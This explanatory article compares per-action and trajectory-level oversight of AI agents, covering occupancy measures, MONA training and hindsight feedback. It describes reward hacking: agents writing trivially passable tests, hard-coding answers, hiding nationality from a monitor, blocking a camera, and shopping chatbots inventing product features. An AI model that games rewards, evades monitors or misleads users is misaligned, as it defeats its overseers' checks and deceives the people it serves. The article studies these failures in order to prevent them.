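# Judging AI agents by the situations they steer toward rather than by individual actions

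## Actions, trajectories and the distribution of states an agent visits

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task through a series of actions, each of which changes the situation in which it takes the next. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM) and act by calling tools to run commands, edit documents or send messages. People who oversee an agent can use per-action oversight, in which they examine each action separately and approve, score or block it. They can also make an aggregate judgment of the situations the agent's behavior leads to over a whole run or many runs. The two methods can disagree, because an action that looks alarming may change nothing, and a thousand actions that each look harmless can together lead to a situation nobody wanted.

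Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards for what it does. For an assistant that manages a company's files, the *state* is its situation at one moment, including the parts of the world it can affect. The state covers which files exist, what they contain, who may open them, whether last night's backup is intact and which request is waiting. An *action* is one thing the assistant does in that state, such as renaming a folder, overwriting a spreadsheet or asking a colleague what she meant. The next state depends on the action and partly on chance, because colleagues edit the same folders and servers time out. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For an LLM agent, the policy is the trained model together with the software that feeds it text and executes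 its tool calls.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, such as one working day. The *transcript* is only the written record of that run: messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Many engineers use the two words interchangeably, but a transcript can differ from what happened. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The file assistant can likewise report that a backup is finished when the backup folder is empty.

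The *reward* is a number for each step, such as one point for every step at which the company's records are in order. Designers can seldom measure what they want, so they usually train on a proxy for the true reward. The *return* is the sum of a run's rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $g^t$, where $g$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 (most papers write $\gamma$). At $g = 0.99$, a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Discounting can be read as impatience, but *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) also describes it as a chance of $1-g$ that the run ends at each step, which suits the assistant better. With $g = 0.99$, runs then last about a hundred steps on average. This second reading fails if the ending depends on what the agent does, for instance if an administrator shuts the assistant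 off on noticing damage.

An overseer might judge a single action, such as whether the assistant should overwrite the customer register. The overseer might instead judge Tuesday's trajectory by asking whether the day's work as a whole left the files in good order. Or the overseer might ask how often the register was corrupt over a thousand days like Tuesday, and for how long. That last question is about the policy rather than any one day's work, so answering it requires a description of everything the policy tends to do.

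### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* is that description. Write $P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ for the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The state-action occupancy measure is then

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-g)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The sum is the expected number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$, with later visits counting for less. Since $1 + g + g^2 + \dots = 1/(1-g)$, the factor in front makes the values for all pairs add up to one, so $\mu_\pi$ is a probability distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the discounted share of visits. Discounting shifts this measure toward the starting state. In the survey's example of a machine that wears out and needs replacing, a run that starts with a good machine gives the good state an occupancy of 0.690, compared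 with a long-run undiscounted share of 0.667.

Expected return follows from the occupancy measure directly. Scaled by the same factor, the return of $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-g)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs of $P_\pi(s_t=s, a_t=a)\,R(s,a)$. Put that in, sum over time before summing over pairs, and what multiplies each $R(s,a)$ is exactly $\mu_\pi(s,a)$:

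$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) expresses a policy's return as the expected reward for states and actions drawn from its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward that depends only on states and actions, including the true reward that nobody managed to write down. An overseer who cannot specify the goal can still compare a new policy's occupancy measure with that of a trusted policy, and occupancy-measure regularization penalizes the difference during training.

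The state-action occupancy $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ preserves information about how the agent acts. For any state $s$ the agent ever visits, dividing $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of $s$ gives the probability of action $a$ in that state. The occupancy of states alone is not enough to recover these probabilities, a point raised in the discussion under the blog post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

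LLM agents choose actions based on everything in their context, not only the current state of the files, which raises the question of whether their occupancy measure is well defined. According to *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), the measure is well defined for policies with memory, provided the memory resets at the start of every trajectory. If each trajectory is one day, an assistant that keeps notes from one day to the next doesn't meet this condition. The natural fix is to count the notes as part of the state.

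### An agent that slips

Suppose the assistant saves its work at every step, and each save has probability $p$ of overwriting the only original of the customer register. The assistant starts in the good state and stays there as long as the original exists. Once the original is overwritten, the assistant is in the bad state and cannot restore the file. Under the reference policy, which the company already runs and trusts, $p$ is 0.001, and under a new policy it is 0.02.

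The chance that the original survives $t$ steps is $(1-p)^t$. The occupancy of the good state is therefore

$$(1-g)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t(1-p)^t = \frac{1-g}{1-g(1-p)},$$

and the bad state gets the rest:

$$\mu(\text{bad}) = 1 - \frac{1-g}{1-g(1-p)} = \frac{gp}{1-g(1-p)}.$$

For $g = 0.99$ that is $0.00099/0.01099 \approx 0.09$ under the reference policy and $0.0198/0.0298 \approx 0.66$ under the new one.

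| | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip at each step | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of being in the bad state after 100 steps | 9.5% | 86.7% |
| Steps until that chance reaches one half | about 693 | about 34 |
| Occupancy of the bad state, discount 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Occupancy of the bad state, discount 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Share of acceptable actions in a 100-step run | 99.9% | 99.1% |

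The occupancy of 0.66 is lower than the 86.7% because it averages over the run, including the early steps. If each step in the good state earns one point and each step in the bad state earns none, the scaled returns are 0.91 and 0.34.

The last row of the table is the awkward one for per-action oversight. A run contains at most one slip, so a grader who marks every other save as acceptable gives the two policies average scores less than a point apart, although the new policy destroys the register in most runs and the reference policy in fewer than one in ten. Of course, an overseer who knew there was no second copy could block the one fatal save, and then judging actions would work perfectly. The danger just isn't visible in the average score, or in the gap of 1.9 percentage points between the two policies' choices. (The same gap is a twentyfold ratio. A measure of difference that works with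 ratios would register more of it.)

A single trajectory distinguishes the policies better, but still not well. Either policy could ruin the register within 100 steps, and the new one leaves it intact in about 13% of runs. Ten runs are much more informative, because the expected number of ruined registers is about one under the reference policy and about nine under the new one.

The denominator of the formula can be written as $(1-g) + gp$. At each step, $1-g$ is the probability that the run ends, and $gp$ is the probability that it continues and the agent slips. The bad state's occupancy is $gp$ divided by their sum, so whether a slip probability is small depends on the length of the run. If runs are ten times as long, with $g = 0.999$, even the trusted policy has about half its occupancy in the bad state.

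### Whether real agents slip at a constant rate

The example assumes that the chance of a slip never changes and that no slip is ever repaired. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the same mathematics for real agents. The evaluation organization METR had collected success rates on software and research tasks. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted these data roughly as well as METR's own more complicated curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

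A benchmark from Microsoft Research closely resembles the file assistant example. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked them to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a ledger by expense category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After ten of these round trips, the three strongest models they tested, all from early 2026, had lost a quarter of the content on average. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after one round trip, and 48.3 and 64.1 after ten. If each had lost the same fraction every time, they would have finished near 41 and 39, so the damage compounded, but more slowly than it would at a constant rate. The scores after the first round trip did not predict which of the two models would do better after ten.

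Other results point the opposite way. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older or smaller models on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps, and found that a constant failure rate per step best described the decline in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But on a task where the agent follows a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen, where a constant rate would predict about 76%. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last, and infers that the failure rate rises, but this inference looks weak. If agents rarely recover from an error, as Mittal found, more of them are already off course by the last third, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error at each step stayed constant.

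Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate appeared to drop as a task proceeded. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones fail early and the survivors are mostly easy, so a constant or even rising failure rate within every task can produce a curve that seems to show a declining one. Zhao also had two open models do the same task at two lengths, and asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. A long task may therefore be harder from its first step. The slipping agent is sound as arithmetic about how errors compound, but it is unsuitable for forecasting how a particular product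 will fail.

### When the actions settle the matter

Comparing actions alone can guarantee that two policies reach similar states if the differences are small enough. Suppose that in every state the new policy's action probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the reference policy's in total variation distance. Then the two can be run side by side so that, whenever they are in the same state, they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that they have chosen different actions at least once after $t$ steps is at most $t\varepsilon$. If $t\varepsilon$ is tiny, the two policies have nearly the same distribution of states after $t$ steps in any environment. For the slipping agent, $\varepsilon$ is 0.019, so the bound is 1.9% after one step. After a hundred steps it is 1.9, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

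Beyond that bound, how closely differences in actions match differences in states visited depends on the environment. In *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) compared pairs of policies in small simulated worlds, both by their actions and by the states they reached. Two policies with nearly identical actions reached very different states in a world with a doorway, because one of them never went through. When chance mostly overrode the agent's choices, even policies with very different actions visited similar states. The action-based distance was also inflated by differences in how the policies would act in states neither could reach.

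Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two comparisons coincide in two settings. The first is a run of a single action, which is how developers usually model the training of a chatbot that receives one prompt and writes one response. The second is a setting where nothing happens by chance and only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as when a model writes a text word by word. The proof for the second setting uses one standard measure of difference, the KL divergence, and adds up the discounted differences along the whole run, so small differences at each step can still produce a large total. A company's file system meets neither condition of the second setting, because its many users introduce chance and many routes lead to the same folder.

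Suppose an overseer has found every action of an agent acceptable, or has found its choices in every state close to those of a trusted policy. For which environments, run lengths and ways of judging an action does it follow that the agent's occupancy measure is also acceptable?

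## The case for judging each action before its consequences are seen

The file assistant in the last section ruins the customer register by accident, and its chance of doing so doesn't depend on who checks the result. Training can make an agent's failures depend on the check. Suppose the company rewards the assistant each night if the backup folder contains a file with today's date and roughly the right size. A file of zeros that meets those conditions earns the same reward as a genuine backup. If the fake is quicker to produce and the reward favors speed, training will favor the fake. The overseer is judging the state of the files, as the example of the slipping agent suggests an overseer should, but using that judgment as a reward makes the evidence unreliable.

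In the strongest case for per-action oversight, the overseer scores each action on a forecast of how useful it will be, before anyone knows how it turned out. The agent then gains nothing from an action that only makes later evidence look better, unless the overseer foresees that effect and approves of it. The drawback is that someone has to be good at forecasting.

### Approval-directed agents and process supervision

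The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such an agent in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, now hosted on Arbital. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur looks for moves Hugh would think good instead of moves that win, as a goal-directed program would, so he plays only as well as the weaker player of himself and Hugh.

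Christiano thought this limit was less severe than it sounds, because Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical. Arthur only has to predict it, so the imagined Hugh can spend hours on each decision, with assistants and powerful computers. He can also rate choices as small as which branch of a chess search to explore next, and many small approved choices could add up to better chess than Hugh plays. The main attraction is that mistakes do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, the result is a listless agent, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a motive to conceal the problem.

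An overseer who knows the outcome can encourage recklessness by rating only whether the choice was right. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for waiting needlessly, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and waiting has about 0.9, so Arthur waits. Hugh can also mark down driving for the risk as it looked at the time.

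The essay doesn't forbid such knowledge. Christiano lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources the imagined Hugh might use, and the ban on looking at outcomes came later.

A more practical relative is process supervision, in which a grader scores each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trace it to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, and argue that it does not by itself prevent reward hacking. The usual training algorithm still sums rewards over the run, so a step gets credit for its own score and for every later reward it makes possible. Such training favors a process that both looks good and leads to a high measured outcome, which includes undetected cheating whose intermediate steps look good. In the discussion under the team's blog post, one co-author points out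 that two choices are involved: what the feedback depends on, and whether earlier actions get credit for later rewards.

### How MONA trains an agent

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from a team at Google DeepMind. In one round of MONA training, the file assistant might propose merging two folders of invoices. The overseer considers the current state, the proposal and perhaps the assistant's explanation, and scores how much the merger is likely to help with the rest of the job. The training algorithm then makes merging more or less likely in that state based on this score alone, so the merger gets no credit if an audit goes well next week. The assistant merges the folders, and the process repeats from the new state.

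In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the policy toward

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \Big[\, r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} g^k\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \Big],$$

where $T$ is the last step of the run. The sum contains everything the action makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues delete the sum and put a forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \,\big].$$

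Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimization is short-sighted, so all long-range planning has to come through $r^A$. Ordinary training shapes the policy's whole occupancy measure because it credits an action with the rewards of the later states it leads to, whereas MONA optimizes the action in each state separately.

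Their Theorem 3.1 states the safety benefit in terms of *control incentives*. In a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects, an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts toward training that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state and reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, only the current step's $r^I$ and $r^A$ count, so the agent has a control incentive over only those two rewards and the state the action directly produces.

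A MONA agent still has an incentive to win the rater's approval by making the rater believe that an action will turn out well, for example with a persuasive explanation. The theorem is also about what training rewards, so a model that has picked up its own goals in some other way may still pursue them over many steps.

MONA need not reduce performance in principle. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the expected future return under an optimal policy. In a more realistic case, the expert is good but not perfect, and the approval is the expected return if the expert took over after the action. The agent then picks the action with the highest such return in every state. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, it does at least as well as the expert from every state. A MONA agent can therefore outperform both plain imitation and the expert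 whose forecasts trained it.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish a single-step reward hack, one undesired action that scores well, from a multi-step hack, which needs at least two steps to work. They built three environments where a multi-step hack was possible and easy to recognize. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash took two steps per run. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards in these two environments and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

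In the first environment, test-driven development, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness and validity but not for how much of the problem they covered, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The hack was to write tests that were correct and very easy to pass. Ordinary training found it. The agent's measured reward rose above that of the MONA agent, while its score on held-out tests of good quality was much lower. Over ten random seeds the MONA agent looked worse by the reward and was better at programming. It had tried the easy tests during training too, but they earned it nothing extra. (The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to make a visible difference.)

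The loan environment involved concealment. The agent's task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitoring model penalized any reference to nationality, including indirect ones. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The ordinary agent's decisions became nearly perfect while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which means that its rewritten text carried the nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent stayed near 70%, about what cash flow alone allows, with or without the change.

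In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. The agent still concealed nationality, so the penalty can't be what taught it to do so. The team suspects the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began, in which case the reward for correct decisions was enough to produce the concealment.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world with longer runs. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it scores higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both, as long as this takes fewer than a hundred extra steps. The researchers based approval on the values of a policy that behaves as intended. An agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in one box, while agents with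 longer planning horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step agent became less reliable, and finishing the task required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

These experiments show that an effect can occur in settings built to produce it, and two-step runs are very different from an assistant's ordinary work. The team also reports a failed experiment with auctions between two agents, in which they expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

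### Why outcomes have to stay out of the approval

The argument behind MONA can be set out as five premises:

1. Training makes a policy more likely to do whatever raises its score, wanted or not.
2. A score that depends on outcomes depends on some record of them, such as a camera, a test suite or a customer's report, and an agent's earlier actions can often alter the record.
3. Over many steps an agent can reach situations so unfamiliar that people can't tell a brilliant plan from one that has corrupted the record.
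4. If each score is a forecast, and no later reward flows back, then altering the record pays only when the overseer foresees it and approves.
5. A hack that fits into one action is easier to catch, and does less damage, than a hack spread over many.

The overseer should therefore score forecasts and leave the scores unchanged whatever happens later. To support the premise about unfamiliar situations, Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be superb. Nobody had to trust the move, because the rules of Go determine who wins. A company has no comparable rules for judging an equally baffling action by an agent managing its accounts.

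The argument depends most on the premise about single actions, which has the least direct evidence. In the blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call it an assumption. They argue that one action offers fewer ways to tamper with sensors, and that designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. It is an open question whether steps that small would still be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes. To score a rewritten loan application, they gave it to a frozen policy, let that policy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. No reward flowed back from the agent's own later behavior, so the optimization was as short-sighted as before. But the hack returned, because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen policy to take nationality into account, and changing the nationality again changed the decisions.

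This approval has the same form as the approval in the proof that MONA can beat an expert. Both are the return expected when a fixed policy takes over. When that return measures what people want, approval of this form makes the agent better than the expert. In the loan task, the return left out the requirement to ignore nationality, so the approval rewarded violating it. Whether such approval is safe depends on whether the fixed policy would complete the hack. In Camera Dropbox it wouldn't, so the approval was safe.

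Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of constructing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they themselves would finish the task, and approves actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The authors expect this often to be the right choice.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction.
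4. The overseer, or a frozen stand-in, plays out the rest of the task, and the result becomes the approval.
5. The agent plays out the rest in a simulator.
6. The agent plays it out in the real environment, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A prediction market could approve the loan agent's hack before anyone has observed an outcome. Traders betting on the agent's measured reward might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, expect a high reward, and bid the forecast up. Forecasting therefore isn't enough for safety if people are forecasting the proxy reward, because even a perfect forecast of a proxy creates the same incentive as the proxy itself. MONA's protection comes from an overseer who asks whether the action makes sense as a way of doing the job, and who wouldn't think of the hack as an answer.

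### The case for hindsight

Forecasts can be unreliable because the agent can influence the forecaster. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise shoppers. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of the conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, mostly from information the chatbot has just supplied. Training can therefore favor overly optimistic advice over accurate advice.

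Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the actual state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect, given that what the user does next depends on $z$. Immediate feedback and hindsight feedback estimate two different averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

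In the first, $s$ comes from the user's own beliefs $b$, which the chatbot can distort through $z$. In the second, $s$ comes from a simulator's beliefs $P^W$, which the chatbot can't distort if the simulator never sees the conversation. The chatbot can then still affect what the user buys, but not how good the purchase appears to be. This holds even if the simulator is wrong about the world, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

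Liang and colleagues call the resulting method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their marketplace, a user wants a feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying one with the feature is worth the lowest price of any qualifying product divided by the price paid, so at most 1. The large model Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. When the evaluator rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of purchases fell below zero, and the chatbot claimed features that products didn't have. Satisfaction and real value rose together when the evaluator learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the conversation.

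They then recruited 200 people to use two versions of a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, with replies generated in advance. Each participant decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep their purchase.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
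| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

An overseer who saw only the first row couldn't have told the two chatbots apart. The result is also a problem for MONA, because the chatbot in the left-hand column was trained in a very similar way. An evaluator approved its answers based on a forecast, and the score was never corrected to reflect the actual outcome.

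Farquhar and colleagues do not dispute the finding. They class flattering advice as a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to stop, and they would rather handle it with scalable oversight, meaning tools that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. They object that judging in hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again, citing their rolled-out loan approvals as evidence.

Most of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from the outcomes they measured. In the marketplace, the measured outcome was almost exactly what the user wanted, and nothing the chatbot wrote could change a television's resolution. The loan outcome omitted a requirement that mattered, so better information about that outcome made the training signal worse. Hindsight gives a better training signal when the outcome is the right one and the agent can't tamper with the record of it. A company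 can often meet both conditions for a recommendation, but meeting them is much harder for an agent whose job is editing the company's records.

Liang and colleagues concede part of this, saying that a single simulated outcome may not capture how causes interact in a long, multi-stage process. The bridge adds another difficulty, because their evaluator only picks the better of two conversations, and that preference contains no information about the stakes. If outcomes are uncertain, a chatbot whose advice is slightly better 99 times and disastrous once would win 99 comparisons in 100. The marketplace hardly tests this, since a product either has the feature or lacks it.

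Two other papers support hindsight more loosely. In the deployment study behind *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings of a language model's answers after acting on the answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes aligning models using simulated long-term consequences, and reports an average win rate of over 70% against the strongest alternative on several safety benchmarks. Neither paper tests whether an agent would learn to manipulate the consequences it is judged by.

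### Who supplies the forecasts

MONA assumes that a good forecast is available for every step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate step-level rewards require domain expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward term gives a policy something else to exploit. *PAIR* (2026) notes that when agents work over many turns, whether a step is correct depends on its context and is hard to verify.

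The obvious way to save effort is to train a model to give the approval. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behavior and one that predicted hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The first two columns below come from data DeepMind released for a neural-network version of the game, and the third comes from Heath's best run.

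| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the hack | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with the intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column means little because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has few chances to cheat. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most used a single random seed. Using a classifier to predict hacking conflicts with the purpose of MONA, because the classifier has to learn from examples of hacking, and MONA was meant to work without anyone who could recognize the hack.

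Other researchers derive step-level scores from outcomes, which takes less work. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model review its own actions in light of a successful result. In *RELACE* (2026), after a run ends, the training program adds the final observation to the prompt and measures how much the probability of the recorded action rises or falls. Both methods score actions individually, but the scores still depend on the actions' consequences. The blog post on MONA rules out step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes" because they restore the incentive that MONA removes.

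*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a milder case. In its examples, rescoring an action takes into account what the environment returned directly afterward, such as the web page a click opened. One of MONA's authors recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see exactly this much, since it seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. An overseer who sees that a click opened the wrong page can mark the click down without learning whether the purchase succeeded.

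### What one step can hide

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, which are common. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, which needs no preparation in an earlier step. A small penalty for long code removed the advantage of doing this. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that current systems probably didn't need MONA, because developers could still spot and correct reward hacking. The problem has since become worse. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes modern agents that often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, exploit the tests themselves, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This weakens the case for waiting, but it only partly supports using MONA, because hard-coding answers is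 a single-step hack.

The second drawback is weaker performance. By design, a MONA agent gives up return that an ordinary agent would collect, and some of that return comes from good plans that no overseer would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's 37th move, but they consider the loss worthwhile where outcome measures are poor and mistakes are grave. Designers can also compromise by letting the agent optimize a few steps ahead and using the forecast beyond that, but the effect is hard to predict. In one small problem that Farquhar and colleagues construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Penalties that keep an agent's occupancy measure close to that of a trusted policy also trade performance for safety, and they don't require a forecast for every action.

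Judging each action in advance also requires deciding how much counts as one step. "Rename this folder" is easy to judge, but "reorganize the company's records" is a project that can contain many hacks. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. Nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. Smaller steps also require more forecasts, and each gives less information about where the work is heading.

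The MONA paper does not guarantee safety, even with well-chosen steps and an honest overseer. The route that looks best at every step may still end in disaster. MONA removes the reward for planning such a route, but an agent can still follow it without planning to, with the overseer approving each step.

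## Harms that no single action reveals

An overseer can approve every step toward a disaster, and how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Some harms are only the sum of many smaller ones, so an overseer can estimate the total by checking a sample of actions. Others arise only when actions combine, and an overseer who checks each action separately will miss them, no matter how many they check.

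### The additivity test

A harm is *additive* if it is a sum of costs that belong to separate state-action pairs. Write $c(s,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Over $N$ steps, which may come from many runs, the total harm is then

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(s_i,a_i).$$

The policy's expected cost per step is $\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, where $\mu_\pi$ is its occupancy measure. This is the formula for expected return with costs in place of rewards. A proposed test for whether an overseer needs aggregate judgment is whether the harm is additive and whether the overseer can read each cost from one action and the state in which the agent takes it. The test follows from the definition of the occupancy measure, but it is not an established result.

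If a harm passes both parts, per-action oversight is enough. The overseer scores a random sample of actions and multiplies the mean score by the number of actions to estimate the total.

If the harm is additive but each cost is too small or too noisy to read, the overseer needs statistics over many actions. Suppose an assistant slightly exaggerates in every email, which lowers its honesty rating by 0.05 on a ten-point scale, while ratings of any one email vary with a standard deviation of 1. A single rating is useless. The mean of 1,600 ratings has a standard error of 0.025, half the size of the effect, so the exaggeration starts to show. (This works only if the raters' errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.)

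If the harm is not additive, no list of separate costs gives the right total, and the overseer has to judge the actions together.

Whether a harm is additive depends on what the overseer counts as the state. If the state includes the full history, every harm is additive, because the overseer can attribute all of it to the last action. This would make the test for additivity trivial, so the test should use only the state that the overseer sees when judging an action.

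The harm from the destroyed customer register is additive under this definition, since each step without the original adds one point. An overseer would still do better to sample moments from many runs than to sample saves, because the damage stays visible long after the action that caused it.

The closest earlier work is Stewart's *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*. Stewart uses "ethical non-closure" for cases in which every action complies with the rules but the trajectory still does harm. Stewart argues that checking individual actions is enough only if three conditions hold. An auditor must be able to see everything that bears on an action's compliance, the pass-or-fail verdicts on the actions must determine the verdict on the trajectory, and adding a compliant action must never make a compliant trajectory harmful. A spam filter without memory, for example, meets all three conditions.

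Stewart's conditions are stricter than the additivity test because they allow the overseer only a verdict on each action. A hundred small exposures to a toxin can each pass a safety limit but together exceed it. Stewart counts this as a failure of action-level checks, but an overseer who records each dose instead of a verdict can add up the doses.

### Rare harms in very many conversations

The largest measurement of an additive harm comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways they might regret. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".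 The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations. A reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of seeing none. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

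Sharma and colleagues measured mostly potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They found signs that the user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted in ways that didn't match their values, such as regret over a message the chatbot had written, in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

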